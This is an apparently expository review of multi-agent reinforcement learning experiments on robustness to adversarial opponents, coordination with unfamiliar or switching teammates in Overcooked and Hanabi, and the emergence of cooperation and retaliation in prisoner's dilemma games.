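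In a second set of tests, Vinyals and colleagues varied how the main agents' opponents were chosen. They measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally likely | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
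| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play reached nearly the highest rating but lost more than half their games against at least one earlier version of themselves. Replacing half of the self-play with games against past versions fixed this without lowering the rating. Training only against past versions also preserved old skills but produced much weaker agents. An agent can therefore look strong on average and still lose to an opponent it used to beat.

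The ratings may favor leagues with exploiters. The test opponents included 40 early agents from a full league, half of them league exploiters, so an agent that had trained with exploiters faced some opponents of a familiar kind.

Vinyals and colleagues also kept 17 strategies out of the full league's training and trained a separate agent to follow each one. These strategies included building flying units early and the "cannon rush", an early attack with gun towers built near the opponent's base. The main agents did better against these held-out opponents as training went on. This is good evidence of robustness to new opponents, but both sides started from networks that imitated human games, so the new strategies were probably not very far from what the league had seen.

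AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players in online games against people. They played under anonymous accounts, which kept opponents from studying them over many games. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be in repeated play. Its published games include losses to top-league players who used uncommon strategies, such as the cannon rush.

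### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An opponent trained to beat one particular agent is a harder test than an unfamiliar one. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe earlier attacks of this kind on self-play agents in simulated robot contests. The adversary could only play the game normally, but it trained against a frozen copy of its victim and found a winning policy in just 3% of the victim's training time. In a game where the adversary had to stop the other robot from getting past, it fell over and curled into a ball. Most opponents would have beaten this easily, but it threw the victim off balance.

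Further training against the successful adversary protected the victim only from that adversary. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained victim, which had also become worse against its ordinary opponent. Czempin and Gleave suspected the victim had seen too few kinds of adversary, so they trained a main agent against a whole population.

The opponents in the population differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a frozen main agent and improving the main agent against all the frozen opponents. After 25 million steps, Czempin and Gleave froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. They usually did this for five main agents, training three adversaries against each.

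One of their two games was Laser Tag, which they made zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player. An adversary learned to outscore a self-play agent on average in fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the number used to train that agent. Training agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents generally delayed this point further as the population grew, though the results were noisy and had diminishing returns. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against the self-play agent.

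Adversaries that kept training eventually overcame the delay and beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the adversaries' average result got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the more robust method. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable adversary training. Some self-play agents were hard to exploit and others were easy, while results against population-trained agents were more consistent.

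The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only the defender knows which one is the target, so the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The researchers couldn't find a successful adversary until they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. The best policy is to ignore these messages, but with 50 possible messages, an adversary playing the defender could mislead a self-play aggressor and earn almost twice the normal reward. To gain an advantage over an aggressor trained with a population, an adversary had to train for at least as many steps as its victim had, and the advantage was still small after twice as many. In this game, training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against 16.

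Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Simple Push has only a handful, while Laser Tag allows more variation. Total training also increases with the size of the population, because every opponent trains for as long as the main agent. A population of 80 therefore takes 81 times as much training as the main agent alone.

Later work on superhuman Go programs found a similar limit. Adversarial training protected the programs from known attacks, but newly trained adversaries could still beat them.

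### Generating better opponents

Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, vary opponents deliberately rather than relying on the haphazard variety that comes from random seeds. Their method keeps producing new opponents, which differ in both strength and style, for agents that infer an opponent's policy from its behavior and respond to it. For strength, the opponents train within a population, and a copy of the strongest replaces the weakest.

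For style, a separate network guesses which opponent produced a given record of play. An opponent earns a bonus whenever its latest step makes the correct guess more likely:

bonus = log q(k | record so far) − log q(k | record one step earlier)

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct opponent, k. When the bonuses are added up over an episode, all the probabilities cancel except the first and last. With ten opponents, if the network starts at 10% and ends at 90%, the total bonus is log 9, or about 2.2. An opponent that plays just like the others earns no bonus.

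The method then estimates how well each opponent does against its best response, ranks the opponents by this score and picks some at equal intervals for training, so the agent meets both easy and hard ones. Jing and colleagues report that this improved performance with unfamiliar opponents over training on a fixed set in competitive, cooperative and mixed games.

The opponents still don't switch policy partway through an episode. Jing and colleagues' agent also represents its opponent using a sample from the previous episode. If the opponent changed policy mid-episode, that sample would reflect the old policy until the next episode began.

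Researchers working on PSRO have recently studied which policy would most improve the collection as a whole. Zhang and colleagues measure this with population exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain against the best mixture of the collection's policies. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a collection of Rock alone scores 1, because Paper always beats it. Rock and Paper together score one third, because that is the most an opponent can gain against a mixture of one-third Rock and two-thirds Paper. All three together score 0.

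The number of opponents is a poor guide to how well they cover a game's strategies. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in some of PSRO's worst-case games, where it adds all 100 strategies or never reaches equilibrium, a different solver would need to add at most five policies. That solver requires information about payoffs from the full game, which is impractical to obtain in large games. Their own method estimates this information, and they report that it reached lower exploitability with fewer policies than earlier versions of PSRO in several zero-sum games.

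### Why this robustness doesn't carry over to cooperation

In these experiments, varied training helped most against opponents that resembled the training ones. The unfamiliar opponents in Laser Tag were trained by the same procedure with different random seeds. Czempin and Gleave's adversaries used the same learning algorithm as the training population, so Czempin and Gleave expected a new adversary to resemble some member of that population. Against opponents less like those in training, results depend on how the network generalizes, as they do for any record of play that never occurs in training.

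Even with complete coverage, an agent would learn something different in a cooperative game. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, including one that switches policy halfway through, so the player doesn't need to notice the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the policy with the best guaranteed result is to always defect, which earns at least 1 point per round whatever the partner does. An agent that sought the best guaranteed result would give up the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation even before its partner changed.

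Exploitability is a misleading target for the same reason. A partner can earn at most 1 point per round from a constant defector, compared with 3 from a tit-for-tat player, so a method that only minimized what partners could earn would select the defector. Cooperating involves some exposure to exploitation. Czempin and Gleave note that agents trained in games with shared gains may be easier to exploit than the agents they trained, because such agents may have learned to cooperate in ways that others can abuse.

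Looking for weaknesses helped the PSRO agents in poker, but it can also backfire. When a poker opponent starts playing badly, the agent gains by exploiting it, and the opponent has no cooperation to withdraw. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may likewise be tempted to exploit a partner that seems to have become more forgiving. But if the partner is actually playing tit-for-tat, the agent loses more from the retaliation than it gained by defecting.

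## Experiments with teammates who share the agent's goal

Teammates who get the same reward have no motive to retaliate, because harming each other would lower their own reward. An agent may still gain by being stubborn, for example by refusing to step aside until its partner learns to walk around it, but only if the partner gives way.

Tolerance also means something different in these games. An agent's best response to a constant defector is to defect, but when a teammate changes jobs, the agent should take over the teammate's old job. An agent that carries on exactly as before has failed to notice the change or doesn't know what to do about it, so its behavior isn't patience.

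### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of these experiments use Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Strouse and colleagues tested fictitious co-play in a version where the cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a delivery point. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

The kitchens differ in how the players must coordinate. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the players block each other unless both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise. In another kitchen, a counter separates the players. One can reach only the tomatoes and dishes, and the other only the pots and the delivery point, so neither can make soup alone.

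If one player has been cooking while the other serves, and the cook picks up a dish, the server has to judge whether this is a lapse or a permanent switch. The server should keep serving after a lapse but start cooking after a switch. Either mistake leaves both players doing the same job, so if changing jobs carries no penalty, the server should change once a switch is more likely than a lapse. With the rates assumed earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (a 5% chance of a slip and a 1% chance of a permanent switch in each round), it should ignore the first odd action and change after the second. Because the players share a goal, the server doesn't have to consider whether the cook is exploiting it or will hold a grudge.

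When a team delivers little soup, miscoordination is a much more plausible explanation than a refusal to work.

### Fictitious co-play with programs and people

Strouse and colleagues trained their agent with frozen partners at three levels of skill. They compared it with agents trained through self-play, through population play (32 agents learning together) or alongside a network that imitated human players. Their agent delivered more soup than all of these with three kinds of partner it had not met in training: a second network that imitated human players, self-play agents and untrained agents. With the second network, it did better than the agent that had trained with a similar one.

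The less skilled partners were essential. The table gives average deliveries per 540-step game, first for the full pool and then for a pool of only fully trained partners.

| Test partner | Full pool | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Network imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the partners' network designs raised the scores in the last column to 7.0, 8.6 and 3.2, but did not improve scores when the pool already included less skilled partners.

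The bottom row is the closest these results come to showing tolerance of bad play. An untrained partner moves at random, yet the agent from the full pool still delivers a good deal of soup. That agent had practiced with other untrained partners, whereas the agent trained only with experts had never seen a partner fail and delivered one soup per game. However, neither agent was tested with a good partner that turned bad.

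In the human trial, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with agents in shuffled order. They earned 10 cents per dish on top of their base pay. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes per person and 3.4 per game across all the agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most dishes. The evidence for this advantage was strongest in the comparison with self-play (t = 12.3, where t is the average difference divided by its standard error), followed by population play (t = 8.2) and the agent trained with imitated humans (t = 7.8).

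Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others. The preference over self-play was clear, but the preference over the agent trained with imitated humans only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Participants preferred the agent trained with imitated humans to the one from population play, although teams with either agent delivered about the same amount.

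The gameplay records suggest two reasons the fictitious co-play agent was easier to work with. It moved in 35% of steps, more than any other agent, probably because it got stuck less often. Like the participants, it also used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favored one. One participant complained that some partners "did not adapt well to what I was doing".

People can change their minds mid-game, and many of these participants were still learning the kitchens, so the trial included some policy shifts. Strouse and colleagues didn't record when these shifts happened or compare play before and after them. The agent's good scores show that it coped with human partners overall, including whatever changes they made.

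### More partners, or more different ones?

Strouse and colleagues also varied the number of self-play agents used to build the pool. When the trained agent was paired with the imitation of human players, deliveries rose from 8.4 with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies the size of the partner pool in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Large pools normally need a lot of memory because every partner is a separate network. Hui and colleagues' method, ScaPT, instead gives all the partners one shared network with a small separate output section for each, and rewards the sections for choosing different actions. They also adapted two older methods to this design. TrajeDi encourages partners to produce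 different records of play, and MEP encourages varied actions across the pool.

The table gives average scores in five-player Hanabi, where the maximum is 25, with unfamiliar partners that had trained by self-play.

| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

All three methods did worse with 15 partners than with eight. Hui and colleagues trained only four agents per setting, and the drops are not much larger than the margins of error, so the decline may not be real. The shared network may also limit how many distinct playing styles the pool can contain.

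In their two-player results, scores depended heavily on the choice of test partners. Agents trained by a method called off-belief learning scored 23.8 with agents from other runs of the same method, but only 3.8 with 40 agents trained in other ways. Plain self-play agents scored 7.7 with those 40. Testing an agent only with partners from other runs of its own method can make it seem able to work with any unfamiliar partner when it has only learned that method's conventions.

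Even a large pool of partners can leave out an entire role. To try to prevent this, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (*POPGEN*, October 2026) had a language model describe different ways of playing, such as concentrating on carrying onions to the pot, and write a program for each. A second model used sample games to check each program against its description, and an advisor model suggested corrections. The researchers then trained a new agent with the finished programs as partners, favoring those it did worst with.

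They tested the agent in four games, each with four hand-written partners it had not met. They measured its average reward and its reward with the partner it did worst with. The second measure matters when partners change, because a familiar teammate may become one the agent can't work with. The table compares the results with those of fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, a 2023 method that trains each new partner to coordinate poorly with the existing ones.

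| Reward with the worst partner | PopGen pool | Fictitious co-play | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Gathering food | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Hunting prey | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 0 | 11.2 |

Teiletche and colleagues' zero scores for fictitious co-play came from training with a much smaller pool of partners than in the original 2021 experiments. They used 12 partners from four self-play runs instead of 96 from 32, and trained the agent for 4 million steps in Overcooked instead of a billion. The self-play agents behind the pool had mostly learned to fetch onions and load pots, and hardly ever served a soup. The agent trained with them therefore had little reason to fetch onions itself, and it failed when a test partner left that job to it. The zeros are weak evidence against fictitious co-play at its original scale, though they are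 good evidence that a narrow pool can cause complete failure.

PopGen's lead in Overcooked is uncertain too. The standard deviation of its worst-partner reward across the five runs was 45, larger than the average. CoMeDi did more than twice as well as PopGen with two of the four test partners.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct programs in an Overcooked pool while keeping the amount of training the same. With one or two programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The reward with the worst test partner rose sharply with three programs, and the average reward leveled off after four. Strouse and colleagues' results leveled off only at 32 agents, presumably because agents trained from different random seeds often end up alike, while the programs were designed to differ.

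The agent trained with the PopGen pool learned to take whichever job its partner left open. With a partner that filled and started the pots but never served, the agent served about eight soups per game and loaded almost no onions. With a partner that only fetched dishes and served, it loaded about five onions and served nothing. However, it never had to switch jobs in response to a partner changing jobs halfway through a game.

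The learner must also be able to use the variety in the pool. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) reports that, in two other team games, even an agent trained with every type of teammate did not play optimally with all of them. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, gave different learners the same pool of 16 partners. In their own learner, one level picks a "skill" to suit the partner's recent behavior and the other carries it out. An extra reward encourages the skills to produce different actions.

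With unfamiliar simulated partners, this agent earned between 18% and 55% more than a single-level agent trained by fictitious co-play, depending on the kitchen. Each simulated partner kept one policy throughout an episode. In a trial with 24 people, the agent also did better than an earlier two-level agent in all five kitchens. Gains calculated from the average rewards range from 30% to 75%, although the paper's text gives 22% to 47%. The trial did not include the agent trained by fictitious co-play.

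### Teammates who switch during the task

Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, had the teammate change its behavior mid-task. Two predators move around a grid and must together capture one of several stationary prey. A predator that starts a capture is locked in place until the end, so if the two choose different prey, they fail. The teammate's type is the prey it is chasing, and the experimenters set in advance when the type changes.

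The agent has to infer the teammate's type from noisy movements. When four other moves are possible, the published formula gives the teammate about a 59% chance of stepping along its planned path and about a 10% chance of making each of the other moves, so a single unexpected step is weak evidence about its type.

The standard approach updates a probability for each teammate type after every move, which makes it slow to recognize a switch. Suppose the agent initially considers two prey equally likely targets, and its teammate chases one for 20 steps before switching to the other. If the two prey always call for different moves, the agent needs about 20 more steps on average to return to even odds. By then, it may have committed to the wrong prey.

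Ravula and colleagues added a detector that uses only recent moves. It builds a grid with a row for each teammate type and a column for each time step, where each cell shows how likely that type was to make the move seen at that step. When a teammate switches types, the row with the highest likelihood changes. The detector is a neural network of the kind used to recognize images, trained on simulated games with and without random switches. With five types, it has 21 possible outputs, one for no switch and one for each of the 20 possible changes from one type to another. When the detector finds a switch, the agent discards its earlier evidence and starts again from that point.

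The detector looks for a switch in the middle of its window, so a window of 20 steps means a delay of about 10 steps. A longer window makes the detector more accurate but slower. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the partnership, unlike in the standard approach. Ravula and colleagues found that their method detected and adapted to switches better than existing Bayesian detectors, which assume that behavior between switches follows one unchanging distribution. That assumption doesn't fit a predator, whose moves depend on where it is and can vary a lot even while it chases the same prey.

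This agent relied on a planner written for the game and a complete list of types. The cooking agent in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* needed a hand-written check to notice that its partners had been swapped. The difficulty of noticing the swap probably explains only part of its lower success rate, because the agent also had to get to know two sets of partners in five episodes each and had less time to benefit from what it learned about either.

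*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate detector. The researchers trained a best-response agent for each of many partners with different hidden preferences, and recorded each pair playing together. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict what the best-response agent would do in a new situation, given several recorded games that were all with the same partner.

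In use, the transformer starts with an empty record. After each game, it adds the new recording and drops the oldest, while its weights stay fixed. If the partner changes, the record contains games with both partners until the old ones have dropped out. Training includes no such mixed records, but Wang and colleagues report that the agent remained stable after sudden partner changes in their tests. An agent can apparently handle a partner change without having trained on one, at least when its memory is short and both players want the same result.

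Other agents that adapt in context have been less impressive. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compares each agent's average reward in the first 20 and last 20 episodes of the same test run. The average gain was small for every method. An agent that learns so little about a partner over many episodes has no obvious way to respond when the partner changes.

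None of these experiments isolates what an agent gains from encountering switches in training. Ravula and colleagues trained their detector on switches but compared it with other detection algorithms, not with the same network trained on constant teammates. The researchers supplied the cooking agent's check, and Wang and colleagues' transformer learned from recordings of one partner at a time. A clean comparison would train two identical agents with the same pool for the same number of episodes and swap partners at a random step for only one of them. By the best-response argument, the agent whose partners were swapped should recognize real switches sooner but also mistake more slips for switches.

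As Teiletche and colleagues describe it, CoMeDi already uses such swaps, but to discourage new partners from sabotaging games with unfamiliar teammates just to appear different. While training a new partner for its pool, it sometimes pairs that partner with an existing one, replaces the existing one with a copy of the new partner at a random step, and counts only the reward after the swap. The final agent doesn't practice with switching partners, because it learns from games with copies of itself and by imitating the partners' games with copies of themselves.

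### Changes in a familiar partner

A teammate's behavior can also shift while its policy stays the same. One of Teiletche and colleagues' scripted partners does this in the landmark game, where two agents earn 2 points by meeting at the same one of four landmarks. Its script has it first approach the agent and then head for a distant landmark. Another partner, useful for comparison, heads straight for the farthest landmark.

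| Training method | Partner always heads far away | Partner approaches, then heads far away |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen pool | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| CoMeDi | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| MEP | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Self-play pool | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For most methods, the change of direction hurt performance little or not at all beyond the difficulty of the unusual destination. The agents that struggled came from pools in which several partners had settled on the same landmark. With only five runs per method and standard errors of up to 0.49, the smaller differences mean little, but the results suggest that an agent must know how to work with the new behavior before it can benefit from noticing the change.

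For small changes, an agent might be able to adjust the policy it already has. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes the other agent's behavior by a parameter κ and the learner's policy by parameters θ. It estimates how the locally best θ changes as κ changes, a quantity called the policy sensitivity, S. When κ changes, the learner starts from

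new θ ≈ old θ + S × (change in κ)

and continues training from there. Suppose θ is the time at which a server arrives at the pot and κ is how long the cook takes to fill it. If every extra second of cooking means the server should arrive a second later, S is 1. When the cook slows down by two seconds, the server starts by arriving two seconds later instead of learning the new timing from scratch.

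The learner has to know or identify the new κ, and the correction is reliable only near the old behavior. It could help with a cook who gradually gets tired. It would be much less useful if a partner in the ring-shaped kitchen reversed direction, because the agent would have to reverse too, and a slight adjustment to a clockwise route doesn't produce a counterclockwise one.

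## Learning experiments in mixed-motive games

In a mixed-motive game, an agent might gain by punishing, forgiving or exploiting its partner, and training determines which it does, whereas in a shared-reward kitchen game it gains nothing by punishing a teammate that changes jobs. Most experiments with learning agents in mixed-motive games test whether selfish agents come to cooperate at all. Few measure how a cooperative agent responds when its partner unexpectedly defects, so much of the evidence on tolerance is indirect.

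### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Two selfish learners that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma only with each other usually end up defecting. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues reported that learners came to cooperate if they played half of their 100-round games with fixed partners that followed random rules. In each round of their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

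It's unclear why the fixed partners would help, because most of them reward defection. Few partners reciprocate when their five probabilities of cooperating are random. In a long game, only about 7% of such partners would reward a player more for always cooperating than for always defecting.

Each learner was a network with a running memory of the whole game. One of the two learning algorithms Weis and colleagues tried was advantage actor-critic, a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the network predicted.

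The other, predictive policy improvement, was new. Its network learns to predict how a game will continue, including the agent's own moves. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, then adjusts the predicted probabilities:

new probability of an action ∝ predicted probability × exp(0.01 × estimated future reward)

The network first trains on 200,000 games between pairs of random fixed players. It then goes through 30 phases of 20,000 games each, retraining each time on the new games and all the earlier ones. If cooperating looks 10 points better than defecting, the odds of cooperating rise by only about 10%, but the retraining lets these small adjustments accumulate across phases.

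The researchers ran the mixed-pool experiment with ten random seeds and also with parts of the setup removed. The results were the same for both algorithms.

| Co-players in training | What the learner knows about its co-player | How learners end up playing with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Half fixed, half learning | Only the record of play | Cooperation |
| Half fixed, half learning | A fixed partner's five probabilities, or that it is a learner | Mutual defection |
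| Learning only | Only the record of play | Mutual defection |

In the last row, the actor-critic result is better evidence that removing the fixed partners caused the defection. When Weis and colleagues removed them for the predictive agents, they also replaced the initial 200,000 games with random moves, so either change could have caused the defection. The actor-critic agents had no such pretraining, and they also defected without fixed partners.

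The middle row shows that varied partners are not enough by themselves. Weis and colleagues conclude that the learner has to infer who its partner is. However, the label both removes the need for inference and lets the network use one policy for fixed partners and a completely separate one for learners, in which case nothing the agent learns from the fixed half of the pool has to carry over to the other half. A label that gave only "fixed" or "learning", without the five probabilities, would help to separate these explanations.

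### Extortion, and what happens when two extorters meet

To explain the cooperation, Weis and colleagues draw on extortion, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation its co-player's best option but keeps the larger share of the gains.

Suppose an extorter cooperates with a probability of five in seven after its co-player cooperates, and never after its co-player defects. A co-player that always defects averages 0 points per round in the long run. One that always cooperates gains 1 point in about five rounds out of seven and loses 1 point in the other two, for an average of 0.43. The extorter averages 1.29, three times as much. A co-player that only maximizes its own reward should therefore cooperate despite the unequal split.

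*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) had already linked extortion to cooperation in experiments with two kinds of learner. Naive learners adjust to whatever their co-player does, while learning-aware agents account for how their own play will change what the co-player learns. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, but when two learning-aware agents met, their extortion turned into cooperation. Cooperation emerged in pools that contained both kinds, but not in pools of learning-aware agents alone.

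Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that adapts within an episode can take the place of the naive learner. To test this, they first trained an agent only with random fixed partners, and it learned to adapt to each of them. They then trained a new agent against a frozen copy of the first, and the new agent learned to extort the copy.

The predictive extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned through mutual cooperation. The actor-critic extorter earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen actor-critic agent may have been easier to exploit, or that its extorter may have found a better strategy. That extorter played less regularly than the predictive one, which suggests it was using a complex attack on one particular opponent.

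Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative, within episodes as well as over training. The simple extorter above shows how this can happen. Two copies of it end up defecting forever and earning 0, because neither cooperates after a defection. If one begins to forgive a tenth of defections, it earns 0.08 points per round and its co-player earns 0.23. Selfish learning therefore favors forgiveness, even though the co-player gains more. If both forgive three tenths of defections, each earns 0.51. The extorters in the experiment could use the whole record of play and may not have followed such a simple rule, but the incentive is similar.

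The last stage was less reliable with actor-critic. The extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but with some of the five random seeds they later returned to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

These experiments show that each step can happen on its own. The evidence that the steps also explain the mixed-pool result comes mainly from games early in that training. Learners in those games tried to extort each other in the opening rounds, and cooperation then increased. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not block extortion in the mixed pool to see whether cooperation would still emerge.

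### Did the mixed pool teach tolerance?

Because no partner in the pool changed its policy during a game, the agents had little practice with a cooperative partner whose behavior changed independently of their own actions. Neither the main experiments nor those in the appendices test how the agents respond to such a partner. A suitable test would force one player to defect after 50 rounds of cooperation and record how long the other retaliated.

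The high rate of cooperation hints at how the agents respond to defection. If both players' moves still vary at random, some games will include accidental defections. With a 1% chance of a slip on each move, for example, 87% of 100-round games would contain at least one. Two grim-trigger players would then rarely cooperate to the end, which would lower their average rate of cooperation. Sustained cooperation therefore makes such extreme retaliation unlikely, unless the trained agents had almost stopped slipping. It is much less useful for distinguishing tit-for-tat from a more forgiving strategy.

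Early in training, the learners mostly defected once they had identified a fixed partner that did not reciprocate. Defecting is the best response even to a partner that always cooperates, so this behavior need not be retaliation. If a reciprocating partner suddenly became erratic, its history of moves would start to resemble those of the fixed partners, and the agent might well stop cooperating. How soon it stopped would depend on how heavily it weighs recent moves, which Weis and colleagues did not measure.

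The agents' ability to adapt also makes them vulnerable to extortion, because an agent that cooperates more when cooperation raises its reward will do so with an extorter as well as with a fair partner. It is unclear how vulnerable the final agents are, since the extorters trained against an agent that had met only fixed partners. The final agents had learned to cooperate in the mixed pool, and experience with other extorters might have made them harder to exploit.

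### Retaliation when agents choose their partners

Some earlier experiments did produce clear retaliation. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) let selfish learners choose whom to play with. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and picked a partner, who could not refuse. The pair then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 4 while its partner got 0.

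With random matching, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting. With partner selection, their behavior, averaged over 14 runs, went through several phases.

| Training episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | To defect, because they could not yet choose partners well |
| From about 2,500 | To pick partners that had cooperated, and exploit them |
| From about 5,000 | To defect against exploiters, which made exploitation less common |
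| About 10,000 | To cooperate often enough that mutual cooperation became the most common outcome |
| After about 15,000 | To cooperate in most games, with tit-for-tat the main strategy |

Cooperating benefited agents because it attracted partners. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point in the current game but earns 3 points from each additional game of mutual cooperation. It therefore gains overall if cooperating brings it more than one such game for every three times it cooperates.

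This incentive explains cooperation better than it explains retaliation. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and shows others the same good record whether its partner cooperates or defects. A selfish agent therefore has little direct reason to treat defectors differently. Anastassacos and colleagues note that unconditional cooperators earned the most during the third phase. These cooperators benefited when other agents' retaliation kept exploiters in check, without damaging their own records by retaliating.

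Agents in this experiment could not have learned to be generous, because they remembered only the co-player's last move. That left them four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its reverse. Only tit-for-tat could punish defectors and cooperate with cooperators. Its success does not show that agents would have rejected a more forgiving strategy if they could have learned one.

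The records also let retaliation spread to third parties. An agent sees that its partner defected last time, but not whether the partner was punishing someone. Suppose a tit-for-tat player defects by accident and then picks another tit-for-tat player. The first player now cooperates, but the second defects because of the first player's bad record. The second player then has a bad record, so its next partner will defect against it. Only an unconditional cooperator or another accident can end the chain.

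Random exploration kept causing such accidents. Agents chose a move at random 5% of the time, so about 2.5% of moves differed from the ones they preferred. More exploration moved the population through the phases faster, but it also made cooperation harder to maintain and left the population less cooperative. With too little exploration, the population did not become cooperative even after twice as many episodes.

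### Not knowing whether a partner is on your side

Bowen Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (OpenAI, 2020) varied the agents' motives instead of letting them choose partners. During training, each agent's reward depended partly on its co-players' rewards, in proportions that changed from episode to episode. Each agent saw only a noisy estimate of these proportions and was told how noisy its estimate was. In the tests, the agents were entirely selfish and knew it.

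In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses 2 points and its partner gains 4. An agent therefore gains by cooperating, even in a single round, if its partner's reward makes up more than a third of its own. Baker's sampling rules give two agents no shared reward in half of the episodes. In the other half, the partner's share exceeds one third with a probability of three quarters. Overall, an agent has a direct motive to cooperate in about 38% of episodes.

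An agent with a poor reading of whether it shares rewards with its partner can learn more by watching how the partner behaves. A partner that cooperates is more likely to share rewards with the agent, so it makes sense to cooperate in return, while one that defects is more likely to be a rival. Baker expected agents to learn to reciprocate this way and to keep doing so after the shared rewards were gone.

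The agents played ten rounds on average in training and exactly ten in testing. Over ten runs, ordinary selfish agents ended up always defecting, while agents trained with random preferences cooperated with each other. The agents trained with random preferences defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator.

| Training condition | Behavior in the prisoner's dilemma |
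|---|---|
| Each agent has its own reading and its own level of uncertainty | Cooperation with each other, defection against defectors |
| Separate readings, same level of uncertainty | Cooperation with each other, but often with constant defectors too |
| Both agents have the same reading and the same uncertainty | Always defect |
| Teammates share rewards equally, with no uncertainty | No reciprocity |

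The agents therefore had to know different things, so that each could learn something from the other's moves. Uncertainty alone was not enough. Baker also found that replacing 10% of the agents in training with earlier versions of themselves made reciprocity much more stable.

Baker's main test of reciprocity pairs the agents with a constant defector and a constant cooperator, so it cannot show whether they forgive. Over ten rounds, both tit-for-tat and grim trigger defect nine times against the defector and never against the cooperator. The two strategies differ only when a defector starts cooperating again. Baker does note that tit-for-tat players cannot recover from an error.

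The training may have discouraged forgiveness. Preferences stayed the same throughout an episode, so a defection was evidence of a lasting conflict of interest. An agent could discount an occasional random move, but it never had a partner whose motives improved halfway through. Changing the preferences during some episodes would have given agents a reason to reconsider a partner that had defected.

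A three-player version tested whether agents could keep track of one another's behavior. An agent first built a history of cooperation with one partner, then watched that partner play against a player that always defected, and finally played with both. The ideal agent would have cooperated with its old partner and defected against the defector. With some random seeds, agents cooperated up to 60% more with the old partner than with the defector. They did far better when training included more games with earlier versions of themselves.

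This result is directly relevant to a policy shift because the old partner might have defected while playing against the defector. To keep cooperating with the old partner, the agent would have to recognize that this partner had been provoked. However, the result gives only the difference between the two partners, so it doesn't show how the agent responded to any particular defection.

### Different preferences, same response

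Three years later, another experiment with varied preferences found no reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, first trained partners with different social value orientations. This term from psychology describes how much weight people give to their own and other people's outcomes. The researchers expressed it as an angle θ:

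effective reward = own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

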